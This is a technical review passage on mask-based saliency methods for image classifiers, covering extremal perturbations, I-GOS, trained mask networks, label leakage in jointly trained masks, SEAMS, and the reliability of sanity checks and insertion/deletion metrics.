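m_a = the smooth mask with ‖m‖₁ = aN that maximises S_c(Φ(x₀; m))

This definition has no competing terms to balance. A statement such as "this is the best fifth of the image to keep" also means the same thing for every image and network, if the fill and the required smoothness are the same.

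Gradient descent needs some way to hold the area at its target. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from smallest to largest and compare them with an ideal list r_a, which has (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones. The penalty is the sum of squared differences:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

For ten pixels and an area of 0.2, the ideal list is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and seven zeros has the required total of 2. But in sorted order, its eighth value is 0.5 where the ideal list has 0, and its ninth is 0.5 where the ideal list has 1, so the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The table compares this with a simpler penalty on the total alone.

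| Mask values | Total | Squared error of the total | Sorted penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two ones, eight zeros | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1, two 0.5s, seven zeros | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten values of 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Three ones, seven zeros | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The simpler penalty is the same for the first three masks. The sorted penalty also pushes the values towards 0 and 1, so the mask selects particular pixels. In the seal example, a mask that keeps half of each face receives the same simpler penalty as one that keeps a whole face. The sorted penalty rules out the half-and-half mask, but which face the search keeps is still arbitrary. The sorted penalty has its own weight, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the arithmetic allows, so its exact value should have little effect on the result.

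Smoothness comes from the way the software builds the mask. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which pulls isolated ones down and works against the push towards binary values. Fong and colleagues use a max-convolution instead, which replaces the average with a maximum:

m(u) = max_v k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the unsmoothed mask and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off on either side. If m̄ is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the bump is 0.5, 1, 0.5, ordinary smoothing, with the weights scaled to sum to one, gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which keeps the peak at 1. Fong and colleagues prove that the smoothed mask never changes more steeply than the bump does, which makes fine swirls impossible. In practice they use a softened maximum, because a true maximum passes gradients back to only a few values.

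To find the smallest sufficient area, Fong and colleagues compute a mask for each of six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image) and take the smallest one whose logit reaches a threshold, which they set at the logit of the full image. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than the full image, and hiding roughly the same region, about 20% of the image, lowered the logit as much as blurring the whole image did.

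The same search can select channels inside the network instead of pixels. Fong and colleagues show an image for which 25 of the 528 channels in one of GoogLeNet's later layers were enough to keep the logit at its original level. Because a channel has no obvious meaning, they also generated images that show what activates the selected channels.

Fixing a mask's area removes some of the tuning, but users still have to match the area to the size of the objects in their dataset, as Singh and Namboodiri (2024) point out in *Saliency As A Schedule*. Fong and colleagues, for example, used smaller areas for COCO, a collection of photographs with small objects, than for PASCAL. Singh and Namboodiri avoid choosing an area by optimising a single ranking of the pixels. The ranking generates twenty masks of increasing area, each containing the smaller ones, and the search improves the score over all of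 them together. Extremal masks need not be nested, because each comes from a separate search.

### Would a smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues claim that if a* is the smallest mask area that reaches the threshold, then no smaller mask does. This is a strong claim because a single mask would then describe a whole family of edits, including all the smaller masks that nobody has tried.

The claim follows from the definition. If a smaller smooth mask reached the threshold, the best mask of that area would reach it too, and a* would not be the smallest such area. But this holds only if the search finds the best mask at every area, which is a global optimum. Gradient search guarantees at most a local one, a mask that no small adjustment improves. When the search fails to reach the threshold at 10% of the image, a sufficient mask of that size may still exist. The coarse list of areas adds uncertainty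 even if every search is perfect. If the search succeeds at 40% and fails at 20%, the true minimum could lie anywhere between them.

There is some evidence that gradient search misses small masks. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group behind I-GOS, compares mask optimisation with beam search, which builds regions patch by patch and keeps several of the best candidates at each stage. With the same 49 patches and 90% threshold as Shitole and colleagues, beam search found small sufficient regions in 5,000 ImageNet images significantly more often than I-GOS or Grad-CAM. The comparison did not include extremal perturbations, but it shows that a smaller region can exist where gradient search has not found one. An extremal mask is therefore better read as the smallest region found. It still gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest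 sufficient region, because a single run of the network can confirm that the mask is sufficient.

Fong and colleagues also used the masks to study how networks combine evidence. For each image, they checked whether, among areas below a*, a larger area always gave at least as high a logit. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly integrate evidence monotonically.

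That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The search picks the most helpful region at each area, so the result shows that revealing more of an image usually raises the score when the extra part is well chosen. Revealing some other part may still lower the score, as in Kelly and Chockler's example, where adding a few pixels changed the classification from ladybug to newt. The test also stops just before the logit reaches its original level. In the porcupine photograph, the logit must fall at some point after 15%, because the full image scores lower. Where a* is 5% or 10%, the test examines at most one area, so it passes automatically.

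### I-GOS and iGOS++

Qi and colleagues show examples of poor local optima. The 2017 method marked a person in a photograph labelled "yawl", a kind of sailing boat, and the grass in a photograph of an impala. Such masks could also look strange because the classifier relied on strange features, so the value of the objective is better evidence than the pictures. Qi and colleagues ran the 2017 search and I-GOS on the same objective with three settings of the weights, and I-GOS reached a lower value each time, for example 0.22 against 0.33. Whatever the network relied on, the 2017 search had on average stopped at masks that did not minimise the objective.

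I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) uses the fact that blurring the whole image is known in advance to destroy the score. The earlier search follows the gradient at the current mask, whereas I-GOS averages the gradients at about twenty points between the current mask and full blur. This average points more directly towards edits that lower the score.

The two seal faces show why this helps. Let the mask scale the faces by m₁ and m₂, so that the score is min(1, m₁ + m₂), and let the price of removal be 0.1 per face. The objective is 1 for the untouched image and 0.2 with both faces removed, so removing both is the best solution. But at the untouched image, the gradient of the score is zero. Only the price of removal has any effect, and it keeps the mask where it is. The averaged gradient also takes in points where both faces are dimmed below half strength, and there the score does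 respond. It comes to 1/8, or 0.125, for each face. This is more than the price of 0.1, so the mask starts to remove the faces. At a price of 0.2, removing both would still be the best solution, but I-GOS would be stuck as well. (The starting disc in the 2017 method avoids this particular trap, because the score has already collapsed when the search begins.)

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that I-GOS still stops at local optima in some cases, and that optimised masks usually work badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. The second weakness seriously limits the use of these masks for finding out why a classifier made a mistake.

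The table gives their results for ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet images. The grid is the number of separate values in the map.

| Method | Grid | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 mask | 224 × 224 | 0.047 | 0.496 | 17.0 |
| I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 0.042 | 0.585 | 6.1 |
| 2017 mask | 7 × 7 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 14.2 |
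| I-GOS | 7 × 7 | 0.161 | 0.663 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.168 | 0.652 | under 1 |

On the coarse grid, Grad-CAM beat the 2017 mask on both scores and came close to I-GOS. This is a good result for Grad-CAM, because the mask methods optimise almost exactly what the deletion score measures, with the same kind of blur. The stronger argument for masks is resolution, since a mask can use a grid of any size, while Grad-CAM cannot produce a finer map from the last layer of this network. Scores on different grids are not directly comparable, because a coarse map reveals larger pieces of the image with more of their context, which raises the insertion score.

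According to the 2021 retrospective, I-GOS tends to mark enough of a feature to disrupt it without covering the whole feature. Removing a small piece of each of a spider's legs may be enough to lower the score, but the network would not recognise a spider from the removed pieces alone. *iGOS++* (2020) traces the problem to earlier methods' reliance on removing evidence. It optimises for deletion and preservation together, so the score has to fall when the marked region is removed and stay high when only that region is visible. Fong and colleagues offer a similar hybrid.

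iGOS++ also changes the smoothness penalty. The new version, bilateral total variation, multiplies the cost of each change in the mask by exp(−∇I(u)²/σ²), where ∇I(u) is the change in the photograph at the same place and σ sets the scale. A mask edge is expensive in the middle of a uniform surface and cheap along a visible boundary. This prevents scattered masks at high resolution. It may also pull masks towards the outlines of objects, which would make them look more convincing to people without making them more faithful. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% on the 7 by 7 grid and from 59% to 72% on finer ones. Since the method optimises insertion directly, some of that gain is to be expected.

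### The cost of a search

Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, while the 2017 mask takes 300 of each at its usual settings. Qi and colleagues allowed up to 500 when they timed it. I-GOS converged after a mean of 13 steps, but each step averages about twenty gradients and then tries several step lengths. Extremal perturbations take the most computation. Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 steps for each mask area, or 9,600 for the six areas used on a single image.

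A wait of 6 or 17 seconds hardly matters for one photograph, but it adds up over a whole dataset. At 14 seconds per image, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about eight days on the single graphics card that Qi and colleagues used. Grad-CAM would finish in 25 minutes at the 0.03 seconds per image that Dekdegue and colleagues measured on their own hardware.

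## Networks trained to produce masks, and newer mask objectives

Optimising a mask is slow because the search starts over for every image. The alternative is to train a second network on many images to produce a mask for a new image in a single forward pass. Dabkowski and Gal built such a network in 2017, and it processes more than a hundred images per second on a standard graphics card.

### Learning to mask

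The training loss judges a mask M much as a per-image search would. For an image X and a class c, with f_c as the softmax probability, it is:

L(M) = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV is the total variation of the mask and AV its average value, so the first two terms favour smooth, small masks. Φ(X, M) keeps the pixels where M is 1 and replaces the rest. The third term is low when the classifier gives the class a high probability from the kept region alone, and the fourth is low when it gives the class a low probability from the rest of the image. The exponent λ₄, set to 0.3 for ImageNet, keeps the gradient of the fourth term large when that probability is already small. At a probability p of 0.01, the slope of p^0.3 is about 7.5, compared with 1 for p itself.

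Where a per-image search adjusts the mask values of one image, training adjusts the weights of the mask network, so every training image affects how the network will mask all the others. One training step runs as follows:

1. The mask network receives an image and a class. Its encoder, a ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify ImageNet, computes feature maps at several resolutions.
2. A filter dims the positions in the coarsest feature maps that do not match a learned description of the class.
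3. Further layers enlarge the result and bring in the finer feature maps, which lets the mask follow outlines.
4. The classifier under study runs on the image with the marked region kept, and again with it removed.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the mask network. The classifier and the encoder do not change.

At first the mask network ignored the class it was given and marked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supply a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, apply only the area penalty, so that the best output is an empty mask. They also choose the fill at random, either blur or a noisy constant colour, so that the network cannot adapt to one kind of fill.

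Each of three classifiers had its own mask network, trained on 250,000 ImageNet images. For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around the masks had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for masks optimised separately for each image, 41.7% for the plain gradient and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre.

This is a clear gain in human agreement, but some of it may come from the encoder. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can probably find a dog whether or not GoogLeNet relies on the dog. The masks do depend on the classifier to some extent, since those for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, were larger and had an error of 39.8%. Dabkowski and Gal accept that the mask network may have its own biases. They also trained a mask network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and obtained clear masks. A pretrained encoder is therefore unnecessary, but it may still have influenced the masks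 where they used one.

### A mask for every class

In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues train a network called the Explainer that produces a separate mask for every class in one pass. They start it from random weights so that it uses no knowledge from other data. The loss again has four parts. The classifier should give the right labels when given only the marked regions and be as uncertain as possible when given only the rest. The masks should be smooth, and their area should be small but within set limits. Masks for classes that are absent from the photograph should be empty.

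Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks are specific to a class by applying the mask for one class to photographs of another. The table gives VGG-16's average softmax probability of "dog" for photographs of dogs from PASCAL VOC.

| Mask applied | Explainer | Explainer network with the 2017 loss | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 57.6% | 61.2% | 41.9% |
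| Cat | 5.9% | 57.6% | 8.2% |
| Person | 4.6% | 58.8% | 4.4% |

With 20 classes, an undecided classifier would give each 5%. The Explainer's dog mask keeps nearly all the evidence, while its cat mask keeps almost none. The middle column reflects only Dabkowski and Gal's loss, not their original network, because that network could not handle photographs with several labels.

The comparison with outlines drawn by people is less favourable. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the mask and outline agree, and overlap is defined as in the comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

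| Classifier, dataset | Accuracy: Explainer | Accuracy: best other method | Accuracy: empty mask | Overlap: Explainer | Overlap: whole image marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, VOC | 74.6% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50, VOC | 73.6% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 33.7% |
| VGG-16, COCO | 69.9% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 65.3% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 27.4% | 29.6% |

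On COCO, an empty mask beats every method on accuracy, because the objects cover only about 30% of the average image. With ResNet-50, the Explainer also scores lower on overlap than a mask that marks the whole image. Stalder and colleagues found ResNet-50 harder to explain than VGG-16, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate. The difference could come from which parts of the image the classifier uses or from a failure in training the Explainer, and a user who sees only the mask cannot tell which.

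The Explainer also learns from each photograph's true labels, not from the classifier's predictions. This could teach it to mark what the classifier should have recognised. But it did not always keep to the object. For one photograph of a train, its mask included the tracks, as did every other method's map.

### Masks that give away the label

A mask network sees the whole image, so it could recognise the object itself and pass on the answer through its choice of pixels. Suppose that photographs show a cat or a dog equally often, and that the top corners are always the same plain grey. A mask network and a classifier train together, with a loss that favours correct labels and small masks. They can settle on this code:

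| Photograph | Only visible pixel | Classifier trained with the masks | Classifier trained on randomly hidden pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Top left, grey | Cat, 100% | Cat, 50% |
| Dog | Top right, grey | Dog, 100% | Dog, 50% |

The first classifier is always right because the position of the mask's single pixel encodes the label. The pixel shows no part of either animal, so the mask only looks like a concise explanation.

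Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favours such codes. If the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution shows the classifier at most one pixel. They also produced the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using L2X, an existing method that trains both networks together. With a single pixel from each image, L2X's classifier identified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

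A jointly trained mask network can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which one number determined which of two formulas set the label. That number mattered in every case, but three jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time. The mask network could use the number to choose which features to show without including the number among them.

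Their remedy is to train the classifier separately, on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. The hidden positions then have no connection with the label, so the classifier can learn only from the content of the visible pixels. EVAL-X uses this classifier to test masks. Given only L2X's single pixels, it got 11.4% of digits right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X uses the same approach to train a mask network, and its masks gave 93.8% accuracy with its own classifier and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Retraining a classifier on the finished masks, another common test, would not reveal the problem because the new classifier could also learn to read the label from the mask's positions.

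EVAL-X can give fake explanations high scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes fake explanations of text classifiers, made by picking words that tend to occur with the predicted label. On film reviews, ten words were enough for 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, so the fake explanations passed as genuine. The weakness probably applies to images too, since EVAL-X tests whether the visible part is evidence for the label, not whether the classifier under study used it.

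The proof does not cover Dabkowski and Gal's network or the Explainer, because their classifiers are fixed in advance and cannot learn a code. Jethani and colleagues object to Dabkowski and Gal's approach because the classifier was not trained on masked images. A mask network could also exploit patterns that a fixed classifier already responds to, for example by cutting a bird-shaped piece out of the sky. Smooth masks and random fills make this harder but don't rule it out.

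Leakage also occurs with masks that are not trained. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) retrained models on small logic puzzles whose inputs were masked by ordinary saliency methods, including integrated gradients. In the more complex puzzles, the hidden inputs consistently carried information about the answer.

Joint training is still in use. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a mask network together with a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 correctly classifies 68.0% of masked ImageNet images, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. They claim that the masks directly guarantee what information is available to the classifier. This is true of the visible pixels, but the shape of the mask also carries information. Their classifier is also trained to label unmasked images and to represent the masked and unmasked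 versions of an image similarly, which makes it less likely that the mask's shape encodes the label in a simple way. A test like EVAL-X would be more convincing, but they do not report one.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) trains one network to give both a prediction and a set of inputs sufficient for that prediction. In one version, an adversarial attack alters the remaining inputs within a small range, and the prediction must not change. Such small changes reveal little about where the mask lies, but they also leave in place much of the content the mask is meant to hide.

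### Noise inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, leave the photograph alone and hide information inside the classifier. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, adds noise to the feature maps of a middle layer. Let R be one activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across many images. The next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from N(μ, σ²)

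At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The method looks for the values of λ that minimise

L = L_CE + β L_I

where L_CE is minus the logarithm of the class probability, L_I measures the information that passes and β sets its price. If r = (R − μ)/σ is how unusual the activation is, the information in bits is

[λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] / (2 ln 2)

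With λ = 0.5, an average activation (r = 0) passes 0.46 bits, and an activation two standard deviations from the mean passes 1.18 bits. Adding the channels at each position gives a heatmap in bits, a unit that means the same for every image. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

L_I can only overestimate the information, so a region with zero bits is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues add that the classifier may still use such a region when there is no noise. For example, the map could give one of the two seals' faces zero bits because the other face is enough for the prediction.

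One version of the method optimises λ for each image, with ten steps on ten noisy copies. The other trains a small "readout" network to predict λ from the classifier's feature maps. In five of six comparisons, at least one version beat all ten other methods.

### Masks as functions of position

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, represent a mask as a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and a desired mask area and returns the mask value at that pixel. They train the network on one image at a time, using the loss from extremal perturbations. Because one network covers all areas, the mask changes gradually as the area grows, whereas separate searches for each area can jump to another part of the image.

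On ImageNet photographs, 68% of the average mask lay inside the object, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations and 58% for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC the figure was 44%, not significantly different from the 46% for extremal perturbations.

The method can also look for further explanations of the same image by penalising overlap with earlier masks. This helps with an image like the polar bear in the snow, where a single preservation mask might show only the bear. The share inside the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. For one photograph of a boat, the masks marked parts of the boat but also the sky and the water.

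Byra and Skibbe concede that explaining one black box with another may seem less trustworthy. This concern is weaker for their method than for a trained mask network, because their small network does not take an image as input and so cannot recognise anything. Different random starts sometimes gave masks with no overlap, which is a more practical problem.

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also trains a mask network from scratch for each image, but this network takes the image as input. The masked image must reproduce the activations of several layers as well as the output, which should favour regions that the classifier processes the same way as the full image. The published examples use very different settings, with a weight on mask area of 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade. Adjusting the weights until the mask looks right risks making the explanation agree with human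 judgement by construction.

### SEAMS

In one EXP-CAM example, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels and the class probability rose from 0.26 to 0.53. A mask that makes the classifier more confident than the original image did is not quite an explanation of the original prediction. SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, penalises rises and falls alike. It optimises a mask for each image with the loss

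L = E_A[ ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² ] + λ_α α

Here g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, x is the original image and x̃ the masked one. A stands for random crops, rotations and colour changes, and α is a budget for the visible area. The search adjusts α along with the mask, with a penalty weight of λ_α = 2.

Each pixel has a free number ℓ, which becomes a mask value in three steps:

u = softplus(ℓ), ū = α · u / mean(u), M = clip(ū, 0, 1)

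Softplus makes the numbers positive, the division fixes their average at α, and clipping caps them at 1. For example, if four pixels each have u = 2 and the budget α is 0.25, each gets a mask value of 0.25. If u for the first pixel rises to 18, its mask value becomes 0.75 and the others drop to about 0.08. This competition pushes the mask towards 0 and 1 without the sorting that extremal perturbations need.

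If the class probability is p, hiding the whole image adds at most p² to the loss, so with this area penalty a budget above p²/2 is never worthwhile. The budget can therefore reach 40% of the image at p = 0.9 but only 0.5% at p = 0.1, which makes these settings a poor choice for explaining unlikely classes.

The fill combines two altered copies of the image, one blurred and one heavily distorted:

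x̃ = M·x + M″·x_dist + N·x_blur, with M″ = min(1 − M, α) and N = 1 − M − M″

The distorted copy is included because blur leaves colours and rough shapes that may help the classifier. But its share cannot exceed α, and in a test on ten images α settled at 1.2% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, and 1.7% for the transformer ViT-S/16, so the hidden area ended up almost entirely blur. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blur with grey, the mean class probability fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and the probability for a spaniel fell from 0.93 to 0.34. The marked pixels are sufficient when the rest of the image is blurred, a condition the paper acknowledges.

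The main results for preserving the class probability are:

| Measure | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| Overlap between masks from different random starts | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The overlap between the two networks' masks was only 0.13. Different random starts cause much less disagreement, so Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the architectures rely on different evidence.

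Another of their experiments suggests a milder reading. They kept the top 10% of pixels and filled the gaps by interpolation. Masks made for ViT-S/16 preserved a class probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny gave 67.7% on their own network and 60.3% on the other. A region that suffices for one network thus mostly works for the other too. The searches may be choosing differently among several sufficient regions, as with the two seals. (Even a random scatter of pixels preserved 44% to 52%, because interpolation can rebuild much of the image from it.)

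In the same kind of test on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, SEAMS preserved 74.2%, compared with 51.0% for integrated gradients, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. iGOS++ did better when the most important pixels were removed first, as expected of a method that also optimises for deletion. The evidence for convolutional networks is more limited. On a ConvNeXt for photographs of premature babies' retinas, SEAMS scored 65.9 in a deletion test and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

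### Speed, training cost and trust

The times below come from different hardware, so only large differences matter.

| Method | Training beforehand | Work for a new image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained mask network (2017) | 250,000 images for each classifier | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Information bottleneck, readout version | 20 passes over ImageNet | One run of the classifier and a small network |
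| Information bottleneck, per image | None | 100 runs of the classifier |
| SEAMS | None | 5 to 49 seconds |
| iGOS++ | None | 22 seconds |
| Extremal perturbations | None | 40 seconds |
| Implicit function | None | About 3 minutes |

SEAMS performs almost as well when run for fewer steps. With 50 steps instead of 500, it took 5 seconds and still beat the other methods at preserving the class probability with 10% of the pixels.

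Training a mask network saves computation only for large collections or video. One pass over Dabkowski and Gal's training images takes about 350,000 classifier runs, with two per image except for the 30% with a wrong class. The 2017 search takes 300 runs per image, so it could produce masks for nearly 1,200 images with the same number of runs. Repeated passes and the mask network's own computation add to the computation needed for training.

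Once trained, Dabkowski and Gal's network no longer uses the classifier, so changing the classifier's weights does not change the masks until the mask network is retrained. When the classifier makes an unusual mistake, the mask may show what normally matters for that class instead of what caused the error. A per-image search can stop at a poor solution, but it uses the classifier's output for the image being explained. The readout network is an intermediate case because it takes the classifier's feature maps as input.

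A mask from a trained network can be checked in the same way as an optimised one, by running the classifier on the masked image. A trained network could therefore propose masks for a whole dataset, and the slower optimisation could be used only for images whose masks fail the check. Passing the check is weak evidence when the classifier and the mask network were trained together, because the classifier may have learned to recognise the mask.

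## Whether a map reflects the classifier

Running a classifier on a masked image checks one prediction about one edit. Testing whether a map reflects the classifier in general is harder, because nobody has a list of what the classifier uses. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They scramble the classifier, alter parts of the image in order of their importance on the map, retrain the classifier on altered images, or construct images in which they know where the evidence is.

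### Scrambling the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start from the minimal requirement that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals.

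The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when no trained weights were left. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no classifier. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing.

A companion experiment shuffled the training labels instead. A network trained this way can only memorise the labels, so it learns nothing about what a handwritten 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation on such a network still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, whereas the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces.

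The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depend on whether the comparison between maps keeps the sign of each value. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The maps stayed similar to the original when the comparison ignored sign, but when it kept sign, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

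Multiplication by the input explains this. Take four pixels with the values 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. Gradients of 2, −1, 1 and −1 give the map 0, 0, 0.8, −1, and gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −1.6, 1. The two sets of gradients are unrelated, but both maps are blank where the image is black and strong where it is bright. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that the multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map, whatever the weights. The brightness of such a map may therefore mostly reflect the photograph.

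Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. On one measure, structural similarity (SSIM), its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) cites this as a possibly severe problem. Some of the similarity probably comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, since two blurry maps resemble each other more than two speckled ones do.

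Learned masks have been tested less in this way. Fong and colleagues randomised VGG-16 layer by layer and recomputed extremal perturbations, using the version that optimises deletion and preservation together. The masks changed markedly. They show this only with example images, which are enough to rule out the complete insensitivity of guided backpropagation but not to compare the masks with Grad-CAM. For trained mask networks, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that masks became less similar as more of the classifier's layers were randomised. For this test to be meaningful, a mask network like Dabkowski and Gal's would need retraining for each randomised classifier.

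Critics accept that a map should depend on the weights but dispute what the size of the change means. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise does extremely well. One factor in SSIM, for maps A and B, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001. Two identical maps have a covariance of 0.05, and the factor is 1. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of 0, and the factor is about 0.01. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives speckled maps an advantage over smooth ones.

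The other criticism is that scrambling changes less than it seems to. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much. Randomising upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the network respond to it, and the map should still leave the lake unmarked.

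Binder and colleagues also tested the same methods by occlusion, replacing the 30 highest-rated patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation check, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so the two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. This result doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps reflect the classifier. A map that marks every strong edge might also do well, since blurring edges destroys evidence for almost any class.

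Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods appear to fail the randomisation test because of the task the network was trained on, not because they ignore its weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only as a pass-or-fail check on whether the weights affect the map at all. If so, guided backpropagation's failure on ImageNet still counts against it, but the test cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

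### Insertion and deletion curves

Most mask papers, including those on I-GOS and SEAMS, rely on deletion and insertion scores. Deletion replaces the image's pixels with a fill in the order the map ranks them, while insertion starts from an image made only of fill and restores the pixels in that order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class score, usually the softmax probability, as pixels are replaced or restored. A low area is better for deletion and a high one for insertion. The fill is commonly zero for deletion and blur for insertion, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026).

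Suppose an image has four patches, two showing the two seal faces and two showing only water. Let the class score again be min(1, a + b), so that either face is enough. Each step removes or reveals one patch, a quarter of the image, so the area is the mean of the four steps' average heights. In the first row, the deletion area is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

| Order in the map | Score as patches disappear | Deletion area | Score as patches appear | Insertion area |
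| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face, face, water, water | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Face, water, water, face | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Water, water, face, face | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

The middle map ranks one face first and the other last, as a preservation mask might. It correctly identifies a sufficient region and gets the best possible insertion score, but its deletion score is as bad as that of the map that starts with water. A map scores well on deletion if it finds everything the classifier could fall back on, and on insertion if it quickly finds one sufficient region. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a standard data sheet for such tests, therefore recommends prioritizing deletion when the two scores conflict and the user needs to know which features are necessary. It also advises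 against using deletion alone.

A bad map can easily do well on some scores of this family. A map with the value 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it gets a perfect score on average drop, the measure that Dekdegue and colleagues used for Fusion-CAM, because multiplying the image by it leaves the image unchanged. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

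A subtler problem, which affects I-GOS and iGOS++, arises when a method optimises the quantity that the test measures, so that a good score mainly confirms that the search worked. Møller and colleagues take this to its logical end by training a mask network on the insertion area itself. Their network, Ra-NEM, gives every pixel a value. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a number k at random, from one pixel up to all of them.
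2. Add random noise to the pixel values and keep the k pixels with the highest totals, so that higher-rated pixels are more likely to survive.
3. Replace the other pixels with the fill and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the mask network to bring the classifier's output closer to its output on the full image.

Every k is equally likely, so the average result over many draws equals the insertion area. Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM is, on average, more faithful by these curves than the methods they compared it with, and that it passes the weight-randomisation check.

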